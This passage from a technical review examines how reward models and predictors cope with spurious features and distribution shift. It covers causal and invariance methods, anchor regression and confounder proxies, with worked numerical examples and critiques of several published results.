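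It isn't clear why the method resists this shortcut so well. The phrase strongly predicted the raters' choices, and training pushes anything that predicts choices out of the non-causal part. Nothing in the training data marks the phrase as irrelevant. The compression that CausalRM shares with InfoRM may explain some of the benefit, since InfoRM lost only 4.0 points.

CausalRM doesn't address an unseen rater. It gives each response one score, so it can't score the same text differently for an expert and a patient. Jargon also does cause experts to prefer a response, so even a perfect split between causal and non-causal parts would keep jargon in the causal part.

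Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, transfer a reward model from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese. They make a similar assumption, that one true set of preferences holds in both English and the target language. They couldn't test this assumption, because the target-language data were machine translations of the same English discussions, with the original preferences attached.

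### Asking raters for their reasons

We can learn little about a rater's reasons from a choice between two options. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for some toys. If the large box is always red and the small one always blue, a reward model could learn to favour red. The paper's method, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger".

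A language model turns the reason for a choice into a direction in the numerical space that represents the robot's behaviour. ReCouPLe then splits each representation into a part along that direction and a remainder, and training makes the first part explain the choice. In one version, the remainder must contribute equally to both options' scores. In a looser version, it can contribute to the difference between the scores, but must contribute less than the part along the reason does.

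Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on simulated tasks in which a robot should handle the larger of two cubes, then swapped the cubes' colours. The baselines were an ordinary Bradley-Terry model for each task, one trained on several tasks together, and one that also predicted the reasons but did not split the representation. With camera images and two training tasks, both ordinary models ranked only 17% of pairs correctly on the picking task after the swap, far worse than guessing, so they had learned to rely on colour. The model that also predicted the reasons reached 29%, and the stricter version of ReCouPLe reached 71%. With four tasks, in which the larger cube was sometimes red and sometimes blue, the ordinary multi-task model reached 53%, the model that also predicted the reasons 81%, and the stricter version of ReCouPLe 96%.

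The gains were less consistent when the models received object positions instead of images. With four tasks, the stricter version did better than the ordinary multi-task model at picking (77% against 71%) but worse at pulling (86% against 91%). In a separate set of tasks, it ranked 66% of pairs correctly on a task absent from training, against 55% for both multi-task baselines. Reasons were useful even when only a quarter of the choices had them. Accuracy on the two-task picking test without images was then 78%, against 54% for a single-task model with no reasons.

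The researchers generated all of these choices and reasons from the simulator rather than collecting them from people. In the cube tasks, the reason given was always exactly the right feature. People may give vague reasons or not know why they prefer something.

As tested, ReCouPLe removes an unwanted feature, here colour. It doesn't model differences between raters, so its final score for a given behaviour and task is the same whoever is judging. But the reasons raters give could help with an unseen rater if a developer used them differently. For example, "It names the right enzyme" and "I could follow it" suggest different levels of expertise, which is why Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting such explanations.

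Other methods use several choices from the same person. Shirali and colleagues derive a partial correction for disagreement that needs only two comparisons from each rater. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* infers a hidden variable for each user and makes the reward depend on it. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how attentive a person is from their past choices. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue for comparisons among three responses instead of two.

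Even a perfect estimate of each rater's expertise would not show how lay users judge technical answers if they never rate any. Developers can fix this during data collection by asking some raters to judge responses to other people's prompts. In the experiment with helpful and harmless goals, including 10% mismatched comparisons in the training data raised the adversarial model's accuracy on such pairs from 53.5% to 58.9%, although part of the gain may come from learning how GPT-3.5 judges. No design change helped without those examples.

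## Do causal or stable features solve the problem?

A shortcut fails on a new population because its link to the outcome depends on who is in the data. One proposed remedy is to train only on features that cause the outcome. Smoking damages lungs in much the same way everywhere, whereas the link between a type of X-ray scanner and pneumonia depends on which patients a hospital scans with it. A model trained on causal features should still work in a new population if those features affect the outcome in the same way there.

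Nastl and Hardt state this argument formally in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). Suppose the outcome follows a fixed formula of its direct causes plus noise, and the model sees every one of those causes. Suppose also that the new population differs only because something has changed the features, by any amount. Then no weights have a lower worst-case error than the true causal effects.

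The worked example with hints meets these conditions if the software records prior knowledge. A model with a weight of +1 on hints and +4 on knowledge then predicts every score exactly, at every school. Without that record, the model is missing a cause, and the score to expect from a given hint count changes with the spread of prior knowledge. At both schools, a model that used hints alone, with their true weight of +1, was less accurate than predicting the mean score for every student.

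### Training for stability

Developers often don't know which features are causes. Invariance methods try to work without this knowledge by comparing several training environments and favouring relationships that hold in all of them. Let R₁, R₂, … be a model's average error in each environment. Ordinary training (ERM) minimises the average error on the pooled data, which is the same as minimising R₁ + R₂ + … when the environments are of equal size.

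Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the model into a representation φ(X), which summarises the features, and a predictor f, which turns the summary into a forecast. It minimises the same sum, but allows only representations for which a single f is the best predictor in every environment.

Risk extrapolation (REx) minimises

R₁ + R₂ + … + β × Var(R₁, R₂, …)

so it penalises a model whose error varies between environments. A larger β makes the penalty stronger. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) is not strictly an invariance method. It minimises the largest of the errors, which protects whichever environment the model serves worst.

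We can work out all three by hand for the two schools where v, the variance of prior knowledge, was 1 and 0.2. A model that gives hints a weight of w has an error of (3 + w)²v + (1 − w)².

| Training method | Weight on hints | Error where v = 1 | Error where v = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | −0.5 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| IRM | 0 | 10 | 2.8 |
| REx with a very large β | −3 | 16 | 16 |
| Group DRO | −1 | 8 | 4.8 |
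| A separate weight for each school | −1 and +0.33 | 8 | 2.67 |

The best weight on hints is −1 at one school and +1/3 at the other, so no single weight is best at both. IRM therefore discards hints and predicts the mean. Group DRO gives the same model as training on the first school alone, because that school always has the larger error.

REx gives a weight of −3, at which prior knowledge cancels out of the error and only the unrelated reasons for asking remain. The error is then 16 at any school, however much prior knowledge varies there. This model is stable, but at both training schools it does worse than predicting the mean, and its weight is further from the true effect than ERM's. It would beat the ERM model only at schools where v is above 2.2, more than twice the larger value in training.

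### Between causal and ordinary regression

True effects are a better choice when the change acts on the feature itself. Suppose some teachers encourage hints more than others, so that H = −K + e + A, where A is the teacher's encouragement. A is unrelated to prior knowledge and affects scores only through hints. If v = 1 and the average of A² is g, the error is (3 + w)² + (1 − w)²(1 + g). This equals 16 for any g when w is the true weight of +1, but grows with g at any other weight.

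Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues published in 2021, is a middle course. Reddy and colleagues describe it as a balance between using all the observed features and using only the causal ones. It needs a recorded variable like A, called the anchor, that comes from outside the system. The method splits each prediction error into a part that the anchor can predict and a remainder, then minimises

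average of remainder² + γ × average of (part predicted by the anchor)²

With γ = 1, this is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalises errors that are correlated with the anchor. If g = 1 in the training data, the best weight on hints is (γ − 2)/(γ + 2), which rises from −1/3 at γ = 1 towards the true effect of +1 as γ increases.

| Method | Weight on hints | Error at g = 1 | Error at g = 10 | Error at g = 50 |
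|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | −0.33 | 10.7 | 26.7 | 97.8 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 6 | +0.5 | 12.8 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| True effect | +1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The compromise adds about two points of error if nothing changes and does best of the three at g = 10. The true effect does best only when the change is very large. In simulations, Nastl and Hardt likewise found that causal features had the best accuracy on new data only after a strong shift.

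To choose γ, a developer has to guess how much the anchor will vary in the new population. The method also protects only against the kinds of changes the anchor produces. If the spread of prior knowledge changes instead, the part of the error that depends on it is 7.1v for ordinary regression, 12.25v for the compromise and 16v for the causal weight, which makes the causal weight the most exposed of the three to a confounding shift.

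### Sixteen tasks with real data

Nastl and Hardt tested causal features on 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen came from TableShift, a collection of datasets for studying how models perform on new populations. One of these uses data from ASSISTments, the mathematics tutor discussed earlier. Each dataset contains several domains, or environments, so the researchers could train on some and test on others.

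They sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They classed a feature as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. A wider "arguably causal" group added features that plausibly affect the outcome or that both affect it and are affected by it. Anti-causal features are those that the outcome affects.

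In the diabetes task, for example, education and past smoking were causal. Diet and obesity were only arguably causal, because people change what they eat after a diagnosis and insulin can make them gain weight. High blood pressure and health insurance were anti-causal, the latter because people with diabetes have more reason to buy it.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
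|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| ASSISTments | 15 | 13 | 9 | none |
| Hospital readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 | none |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

In all 16 tasks, the best model with all features was more accurate than the best model with only causal features, on both familiar and new domains. Accuracy with the arguably causal features fell between the two, allowing for margins of error.

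This result partly reflects how much information the models had. A hospital model with five of 7,491 features has little information to predict from in any domain. But if causal features were more stable, accuracy should have fallen less with them between the familiar domains and the new ones. It fell more than with all features, although some of these differences are within the margins of error. The benefit of extra features also varied widely. Nastl and Hardt's plot for diabetes covers only about one percentage point of accuracy on new domains, while the plot for income covers about twenty.

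Adding anti-causal features, which are effects of the outcome being predicted, to the causal ones also improved accuracy on new domains. This is plausible because effects can be stable predictors too. For example, diabetes can raise blood pressure by the same mechanism in two populations, so high blood pressure may be as dependable a sign of diabetes as a cause would be. It also helps predict cases of diabetes that arose from unrecorded causes.

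IRM and REx typically did no better than standard models trained on the causal or arguably causal features. The researchers could test such methods on only eight tasks, because the others had too few training domains or too little data per domain. Algorithms that search the data for causes also did not improve on the arguably causal selection. The researchers chose each method's settings by its accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. A developer with no outcomes from the new population would have to do the same, but this procedure puts invariance methods at a disadvantage, because suppressing a shortcut lowers accuracy on that data.

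Nastl and Hardt think their results are consistent with the theory, but that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. They conclude that advocates of causal methods should produce real datasets where the methods succeed. That is a reasonable demand for forecasting, but some available features can still be unsafe to use, as the chest X-ray and pneumonia models showed.

### Accuracy by method and feature set

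Reddy and colleagues think hidden confounding explains why extra features help and invariance methods don't. In the simulation described earlier, where pooling reversed a slope, they report that IRM, REx and Group DRO behaved much like ordinary regression. Adding summaries of each environment's feature values, such as the mean and standard deviation, recovered the slope's correct direction.

The two schools whose average prior knowledge was 0.9 above and 0.9 below the overall mean show why this works. Pooling them gave a slope of about −1, although the slope within each was +1/3. If the model also receives the school's average hint count, it can learn to predict −3 times that average plus 1/3 of the difference between the student's hint count and the average. At a third school where students average two hints fewer than usual, it correctly predicts a mean score 6 points above the overall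 mean without using any test scores from that school, while the pooled line predicts about 2. But if students there ask for fewer hints because teachers discourage them, the prediction will be wrong.

The researchers then trained models with five methods on eight TableShift datasets, including ASSISTments. XGBoost uses boosting, building many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost and the neural network used ordinary training. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The figures come from the slides for the 2026 conference version, *When Shifts Happen*, by Abbavaram (the same person as Reddy), Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues.

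| Method | Familiar data, all features | New data, causal | New data, arguably causal | New data, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.2 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 83.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 78.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 71.2 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| REx | 59.7 | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Paper Notes' *[Paper Note] When Shift Happens*, a web summary of the conference paper, gives lower figures for XGBoost on new data (64.35, 72.80 and 72.90), with the feature sets in the same order.

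Every method does better on new data with all the features than with only the causal ones. Most of that gain comes from the arguably causal features. Adding the rest helps XGBoost by 0.3 points and IRM by 1.9, and makes the other three methods slightly worse. So these averages are stronger evidence for including the arguably causal features than for using every feature.

Between familiar and new data, IRM lost about six points, XGBoost lost eight, and REx gained three. IRM and REx were more stable than XGBoost, but their accuracy was poor, as it was with the weight of −3 on hints.

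The low scores partly reflect how the models were trained, since they are averages over five random choices of training settings. In a further experiment on five datasets, the researchers tuned the settings and trained each model five times. IRM's accuracy on new data averaged 65.5%, against 80.9% for the neural network. But on the food stamps, income and unemployment data, IRM's accuracy was the same to two decimal places in all five runs, which suggests that it predicted the same outcome for everyone.

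On the diabetes data, IRM's average accuracy on familiar data was 42.5%, with a standard deviation of 36.5 points. Those figures would result if two runs predicted "no diabetes" for everyone and were right 87.3% of the time, while the other three predicted "diabetes" for everyone and were right 12.7% of the time. The same pattern reproduces the figures for new data. Ignoring the features may be reasonable if none has a stable link to the outcome, but IRM should then predict the more common answer, so always predicting diabetes is a training failure. That failure alone accounts for about nine of the 16 points by which IRM trailed the neural network on familiar data.

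### Is hidden confounding the reason?

Reddy and colleagues measured how the datasets differed between environments and found all four kinds of shift, in P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X). They take this as a sign of hidden confounding, which can produce all four at once, but other combinations of changes can too. If one state has older residents and also stricter rules for food stamps, the features, the outcome and the relationship between them can all differ even if no hidden variable influences both the features and the outcome. Biased selection or different measuring equipment could do the same. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, a language model, to suggest possible confounders for several datasets. Its list shows that confounding is plausible, but does not measure how much of the shift confounding causes.

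A more basic problem is that seven of the eight values the preprint reports for concept shift are impossibly high. The preprint measures concept shift with conditional mutual information, I(Y; E | X), which is how much knowing the environment E reduces uncertainty about the outcome Y when the features X are already known. A yes-or-no outcome has at most one bit of uncertainty, or 0.69 in natural-logarithm units, so knowing the environment can't reduce it by more than that. The seven values lie between 1.88 and 2.13, above the limit in either unit.

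The rest of the preprint's table shows what the values should have been. Mutual information obeys an exact rule:

I(Y; E | X) = I(X; E | Y) + I(Y; E) − I(X; E)

The preprint reports all three quantities on the right.

| Dataset | Reported concept shift | Concept shift implied by the rule | Shift in P(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 2.032 | 0.078 | 0.068 |
| Food stamps | 2.118 | 0.048 | 0.030 |
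| Income | 2.059 | 0.096 | 0.075 |
| Public coverage | 1.945 | 0.421 | 0.412 |
| Unemployment | 2.010 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Diabetes | 2.132 | 0.058 | 0.048 |
| Hypertension | 1.883 | 0.236 | 0.183 |
| ASSISTments | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.260 |

If the other three columns are right, concept shift is modest in most of these datasets and not much larger than the other shifts. The problem is probably the estimator. Reddy and colleagues' code uses a library called npeet, whose main method relies on distances between neighbouring data points and suits continuous measurements better than yes-or-no ones. The reported values barely vary between random subsets of the data, and the preprint gives significance tests against zero, but this shows only that the estimates are repeatable, not that they are correct.

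#### The shorter formula

The theoretical case for learning separate relationships in each environment rests on a formula for I(Y; Ŷ), the information that a model's predictions Ŷ carry about the outcome. Because the model computes its predictions from the representation φ, it is always true that

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ)

The last term is useful information in φ that the predictions don't use. Reddy and colleagues' shorter formula, for a confounder that affects both X and Y, replaces I(φ; Y) with I(φ; Y | E), the information φ carries about the outcome within environments. If that were right, a model could raise its predictive information only by capturing more information about the outcome within environments or by leaving less of the useful information in φ unused.

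The replacement is valid only if the two quantities are equal, and the causal graph doesn't guarantee that. For the case where the features cause the outcome, the proof uses the graph to argue for two inequalities:

I(φ; E | Y) ≥ I(φ; E) and I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; E | φ)

But by the same exact rule as before,

I(φ; E | Y) − I(φ; E) = I(Y; E | φ) − I(Y; E) = I(φ; Y | E) − I(φ; Y)

The first inequality makes this common difference zero or more, and the second makes it zero or less, so assuming both assumes the conclusion. A causal graph can show that two variables must be independent, but it can't generally show whether fixing a third variable will strengthen or weaken a dependence between them.

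School A and School B, from the first table of pass rates, meet the formula's assumptions but are a counterexample to it. Knowing whether a student takes many hints gives 0.0195 bits of information about whether the student passes when the schools are combined, but an average of only 0.0153 bits within schools. The combined figure is higher because students who take few hints are more likely to attend School B, where more students pass.

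For each of the eight datasets, the difference between the last two columns of the table estimates the shorter formula's error when φ keeps all the information in X. The differences range from −0.013 to 0.053, so the formula may be a fair approximation for these datasets, but this doesn't prove that it holds for hidden confounding in general.

The preprint's explanation of why extra features help has a similar gap. It states that adding a feature related to the confounder always reduces concept shift, but the proof relies on the remark that conditioning "usually" reduces mutual information. Suppose hints have no effect on scores, quantities follow bell curves, and a model predicts whether a student will score above average. Half the students at each school do so, so there is no shift before the model has any features. Adding the hint count improves the predictions but creates a concept shift,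 because a student who asks for one hint more than average has a 24% chance of scoring above average where v = 1 and a 34% chance where v = 0.2.

In *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for XGBoost's results, arguing that boosting implicitly sorts cases into environments that remain stable when the confounder shifts, and then predicts well within each. Their slides present the shorter formula as background, so any step that depends on it needs a separate justification. XGBoost was also the most accurate on familiar data, and some of its lead on new data may come simply from being well suited to tables of mixed features.

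#### Looking for a confounder more directly

A better test would look for something that hidden confounding produces and unrelated changes don't. Reddy and Balasubramanian's *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* says the assumption that no confounder is missing can't be tested empirically, and uses changes between environments to look for missing confounders. Karlsson and Krijthe's *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* starts from the observation that an unmeasured confounder can make mechanisms that should vary independently appear dependent.

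In the hint example, the spread of prior knowledge affects both how much hint counts vary and what they predict. If V is the variance of hint counts at a school, the best slope there is 4/V − 3. Across many schools that differ only in v, the slopes would fall along this curve. If schools instead differed in their marking and, independently, in how freely teachers encouraged hints, the slopes would show no such pattern. The test needs many environments, and a school policy that changed both hint use and marking could produce a similar pattern.

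Reddy and colleagues' advice to learn environment-specific relationships is sound when the environments differ, even without the shorter formula. A separate weight for each of the two schools gave errors of 8 and 2.67, while one pooled weight gave 8.5 and 3.5. But a school new to the model has no weight of its own, and choosing one requires some information about what its students already know.

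## Can a measured substitute for the hidden variable repair the prediction?

A pretest at the start of the year would give the tutoring software some of the information it lacks. Researchers call such a measurement a confounder proxy, or proxy, because it carries information about the hidden confounder without recording it exactly. In the worked example with hints, let the pretest score be W = K + n, where K is prior knowledge as before and n is luck, tiredness and everything else that affects the score. The term n has a variance of 0.25 and is unrelated to the other quantities.

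The best linear estimate of K weights each piece of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its noise. The pretest has a precision of 4. The hint count with its sign reversed, −H = K − e, is a second measurement of K, with a precision of 1. The third piece of evidence is that students have an average K of 0, which has a precision of 1/v. So

best estimate of K = (4W − H) / (5 + 1/v)

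and because Y = H + 4K,

predicted score = H + 4 × (4W − H) / (5 + 1/v)

At v = 1 the denominator is 6, and the prediction becomes 0.33H + 2.67W. At v = 0.2 the denominator is 10, and the prediction becomes 0.6H + 1.6W. The slope on hints, which went from −1 to +1/3 without the pretest, now equals (1 + v)/(1 + 5v). It is therefore positive for any v, though its size still depends on the school.

How much the pretest helps depends on how noisy it is. The last column gives the error of a model trained at the first school (v = 1) and tested at the second (v = 0.2). Always predicting the mean at the second school gives an error of 2.8.

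| Noise variance of the pretest | Best slope on hints, v = 1 | Best slope on hints, v = 0.2 | Old model's error at v = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretest | −1 | +0.33 | 4.8 |
| 1 | −0.33 | +0.43 | 3.9 |
| 0.25 | +0.33 | +0.60 | 2.3 |
| 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

With a noise variance of 1, the slope still changes sign and the old model is still worse than predicting the mean. The noise variance has to be below 1/3 to rule out a negative slope at every school. With a noise variance of 0.25, the old model does better than predicting the mean unless v falls below about 0.14, whereas the model without a pretest failed when v was below 0.6. Refitting the weights at the second school would still reduce the error from 2.3 to 1.6.

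### The latent-shift assumption

Adapting a model without outcomes from the new population requires an assumption about what has stayed the same. In *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022) assume a latent shift, in which only the distribution of the hidden confounder U changes. The proxy's link to U must therefore stay the same. A change in the spread of prior knowledge fits this assumption, but an easier pretest would violate it because it would change how scores relate to that knowledge.

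Under a latent shift, a developer can keep the predictions for each hidden group and change only the weights:

new P(U | X) ∝ old P(U | X) × new P(U) / old P(U)

Suppose School A recorded how well prepared each student was, but School B did not. At School A, 20% of well-prepared students and 80% of poorly prepared students took many hints. If the same rates hold at School B and q is its well-prepared share, the share of its students who took many hints should be 0.2q + 0.8(1 − q). The actual share is 23%, so q is 95%.

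Among School A's heavy hint users, 20% were well prepared and 80% were not. Multiplying these shares by 0.95/0.5 and 0.05/0.5 gives 0.38 and 0.08, or 83% and 17% after rescaling. The predicted pass rate is therefore 0.83 × 90% + 0.17 × 40%, or 81%, which matches the actual pass rate. The correction needed no test results from School B and no retraining.

The repair depends on students' hint habits staying the same. If 30% of School B's well-prepared students took many hints instead of 20%, the same calculation would put the well-prepared share at 79% and predict that 64% of heavy hint users pass, when 84% actually would.

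If the training data doesn't include the hidden variable, the developer needs proxies, and published methods differ in what they require. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use a proxy and a "concept", a variable that carries the features' influence on the outcome within each group. In their hospital example, the patient's region could be a proxy for income, and a doctor's summary of an infection could be the concept. ProxyDA (Tsai and colleagues, 2024) can use data from several sources instead of the concept. Prashant and colleagues' method requires either a proxy or data from several sources. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of changing a feature, rather than predicting outcomes.

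| Method | Recorded in training | Recorded in the target population |
|---|---|---|
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Features, outcome, proxy, concept | Features |
| ProxyDA, without a concept | Features, outcome and proxy, from several sources | Features, proxy |
| Prashant and colleagues, proxy version | Features, outcome, proxy | Features |
| Prashant and colleagues, multi-source version | Features from several sources, outcomes from at least one | Features |
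| Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues | Features, outcome and proxy, from several sources | Proxy |

All of these corrections are fragile when the proxy is weak. Suppose a pretest sorts students into well prepared and poorly prepared, and classifies 90% of each group correctly. If it rates 86% of a school's students as well prepared, the true share is 95%, and a one-point error in the 86% changes that estimate by 1.25 points. If the pretest classified only 55% of each group correctly, the same error would change the estimate by 10 points. In simulations, Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues likewise found that errors grew as the proxy's distributions in different environments became harder to distinguish. Researchers can measure this problem in their own data and treat the affected estimates as unreliable.

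### Recovering the hidden groups

Prashant and colleagues assume that the confounder divides people into a limited number of groups. In one test, the model predicts whether someone has a job, and the hidden groups are people with and without a disability. The proxy combines whether the person has public insurance and whether they live independently.

Training starts with a neural network that reads a person's features and estimates the probability of belonging to each group. A table gives the probability of each proxy value within each group. The method adjusts the network and the table together so that they predict the recorded proxy:

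P(proxy | features) = Σ P(proxy | group) × P(group | features)

It begins with one group and adds more until the prediction of the proxy stops improving on held-out data.

This step works only under three conditions. Within a group, the proxy must be unrelated to the features. The groups' proxy distributions must also differ enough that none is a mixture of the others, which requires at least as many proxy values as groups. Finally, every group needs some recognisable members, meaning that for at least one combination of features, the probability of belonging to that group must reach some level η greater than one half. The possible error in the recovered group probabilities is then at most a constant times (1 − η)/(2η − 1). That ratio is 0.01 at η = 0.99, 0.125 at 0.9 and 2 at 0.6, which is too large to guarantee anything. With only the hint count at School A, η is 0.8 and the ratio is 0.33.

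Prashant and colleagues argue that η approaches 1 as the number of informative features grows. That helps the method find the groups, but it can also make the method unnecessary, because if the features reveal nearly everyone's group, a change in the groups' sizes hardly affects the outcome given the features. The method helps most when some people are easy to classify and many others are not.

Several tables can fit the proxy equally well. Suppose 70% of one group and 20% of the other have a certain proxy value. A table with 90% and 10% also fits, if the network never assigns anyone wholly to one group. The method therefore penalises extreme tables, which makes a wrong answer less likely but does not rule it out. The paper's main text states that the true table has a strictly lower penalty than any alternative, but its proof shows only that no alternative has a lower penalty than the true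 table. In this example, a table with 80% and 20% has the same penalty as the true one, because the penalty depends only on the most extreme row.

The next step is to train a predictor of the outcome for each group. These "experts" share every layer of a neural network except the last, so a small group doesn't need its own full network. The model's prediction is the average of the experts' predictions, weighted by the person's probability of belonging to each group.

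For a new population, the method estimates the group sizes from a batch of features, much as the share of heavy hint users showed the mix of students at School B. It then reweights the group probabilities with the formula above and leaves the experts unchanged.

On simulated data with three groups, the method reached 89.6% accuracy after a large shift in group sizes, while the best other method reached 52.3%. The researchers also tested it on five tasks with US census data. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the shifted data.

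| Task | Hidden groups | Extra information | Ordinary training | Best other method | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Disability | Real proxy | 67.0 | 70.2 | 70.9 |
| Public health insurance | Age | Artificial proxy, 80% accurate | 77.6 | 78.0 | 80.9 |
| Long commute | State | Artificial proxy, 95% accurate | 55.2 | 56.2 | 65.8 |
| Income | State | Several sources | 80.5 | 85.6 | 88.3 |
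| Same address as last year | State | Several sources | 75.5 | 75.5 | 75.8 |

IRM, REx and Group DRO each learn a single predictor for everyone. They did worse than the mixture in every task, even though they received the true groups during training. ProxyDA was at a disadvantage because it needs both a proxy and several sources, and the researchers replaced whichever was missing with random noise.

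Only the employment task used a real proxy. On that task, the method beat the best alternative by 0.7 points in accuracy, which is within the variation between runs, and more clearly in AUROC (0.718 against 0.671). The researchers created the shifts by changing how many people they sampled from each group. In the three proxy tasks, for example, one group went from 5% of the training data to 95% of the test data. This sampling guaranteed that the latent-shift assumption held, so the results show that the method can exploit such a shift, but not how often real populations differ in this way.

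Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues tested their method on real searches from the travel site Expedia, estimating how often users would click on a hotel if it appeared at the top of the list. A hotel's quality affects both its position and its clicks, and they used price as a proxy for quality. Expedia had ranked hotels at random for some searches, which gave the researchers an independent benchmark for 18 target hotels. Their method was off by an average of 4.4 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for the uncorrected click rate in the training data. Adjusting for price as if it were the confounder itself gave an error of 5.3 points. The method's gain was small, and it came from treating price as an imperfect measure of quality.

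### When two hidden states look alike

A proxy may be unable to distinguish some values of the confounder, no matter how much data is collected. For example, an easy pretest might separate weak students from the rest but give good and excellent students the same range of marks. In *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) call such a proxy imperfect, and call a set of values it cannot separate a latent equivalent class. Their example is an inspector who grades drone manufacturers too crudely to notice some differences in quality.

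Suppose 30% of weak students, 70% of good ones and 95% of excellent ones pass, and good and excellent students ask for hints equally often. A new school has 20% weak students. If all the others are good, 62% of its students will pass, and if all the others are excellent, 82% will. The hint counts and pretest scores would be the same in both cases, so the data only narrow the pass rate to a range of 62% to 82%. The pass rate is then called "set-identified". It would be "point-identified" if the data allowed only one value.

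Rahiminasab and colleagues give conditions under which they say a single answer is still possible. Mainly, the training environments must mix the classes in sufficiently different proportions. With two classes, two schools with different shares of weak students are enough. If both schools have equal numbers of good and excellent students, the schools' results imply that 30% of the weak class and 82.5% of the combined good and excellent class pass.

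This isn't sufficient, because applying those two rates at the new school gives 72% whatever its real mix of good and excellent students. The theorem needs a further condition, either that the mix within each class stays the same or that everyone in a class has the same expected outcome. The discussion section lists outcome differences within a class as a case where the method fails. But the paper's formal safeguard requires only that some set of class averages reproduces the outcomes in every training environment, and with two schools and two classes, some pair of averages always will.

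The paper's method, PQAL, is designed for proxies that are expensive to collect, such as an expert's judgement. It chooses which people or cases to request an existing proxy for, rather than looking for new kinds of proxy. The model starts with labelled data from the training environments and estimates how the proxy is distributed for each combination of features and environment. It then requests proxy values where that estimate is most uncertain, which tends to be where it has few similar cases from the same environment. After each round it updates the estimates and adjusts its predictor, using a few known outcomes from the target population.

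The table gives the mean squared error at the largest shift in each of five tests. "A few target outcomes" means ordinary training on a small labelled sample from the target population. The ideal model could use the whole pool of target data.

| Test data | A few target outcomes | ProxyDA | PQAL | Ideal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, continuous proxy | 0.728 | 1.093 | 0.402 | 0.197 |
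| Simulation, discrete proxy | 0.279 | 0.411 | 0.222 | 0.110 |
| Images of rotated shapes | 1.256 | 1.071 | 0.946 | 0.449 |
| Infant health | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| US census | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

PQAL did better than every method except the ideal model in all five, though a simpler method beat it in three of them at the smallest shift. Some of its advantage over ProxyDA may come from adjusting its predictor to target outcomes. In the two simulations, choosing cases by uncertainty gave lower errors than choosing them at random.

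These tests are also easier than they appear. The researchers simulated the hidden variable, the proxy and the outcome in every test, even when the features were real. In all but the image test, the hidden variable had no effect on the features, so it was an omitted variable and not a confounder. This makes one comparison unfair to Prashant and colleagues' method, which had an error of 0.473 on the simulation with a discrete proxy. The method has to infer a person's group from the features, and those features contained no information about the group.

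### When a proxy makes predictions worse

A model that relies on a pretest can become less accurate if the pretest gets noisier. At a school where v = 1, the model with weights of 0.33 and 2.67 has an error of 0.89 + 7.11 times the pretest's noise variance. At the original noise variance of 0.25, the error is 2.7. If students at a new school take the test carelessly and the noise variance rises to 2, the error is 15.1, compared with 8 for the old model that used hints alone. The model with the pretest does worse than the old model whenever the noise variance exceeds 1.

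A proxy can also be unsafe because of what it measures. In *Causal Information Splitting*, Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) study models in which only proxies for the outcome's direct causes and effects are recorded. They prefer features that give a small I(Y; E | X), the quantity that Reddy and colleagues used to measure concept shift.

A good proxy measures a hidden variable through which the environment affects the outcome, as prior knowledge does in the hint example. A better measurement of that variable leaves the environment with less effect on the prediction, which is why the pretest brought the two schools' slopes closer together. A bad proxy measures something that both the outcome and the environment influence. For example, eligibility for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, depends on a person's income and on the rules in force. During the pandemic,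 a federal rule kept people enrolled, which changed the relationship between enrolment and income. An ambiguous proxy contains both good and bad information.

Mazaheri and colleagues try to extract the good part of an ambiguous proxy. In a test on US census data, they used education, commuting time and Medicaid status to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They treated education as a good proxy and the other two as ambiguous. They trained one model to predict education from commuting time and Medicaid status among high earners, and another among low earners. The final model used these two predictions and the person's actual education, but not commuting time or Medicaid status directly.

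Under the paper's assumptions, the good and bad hidden variables are unrelated among people with the same outcome, so anything in commuting time or Medicaid status that still predicts education within such a group must come from the good variable. The theory also requires that the two can in principle be separated. When they can't, some of the unstable information may remain.

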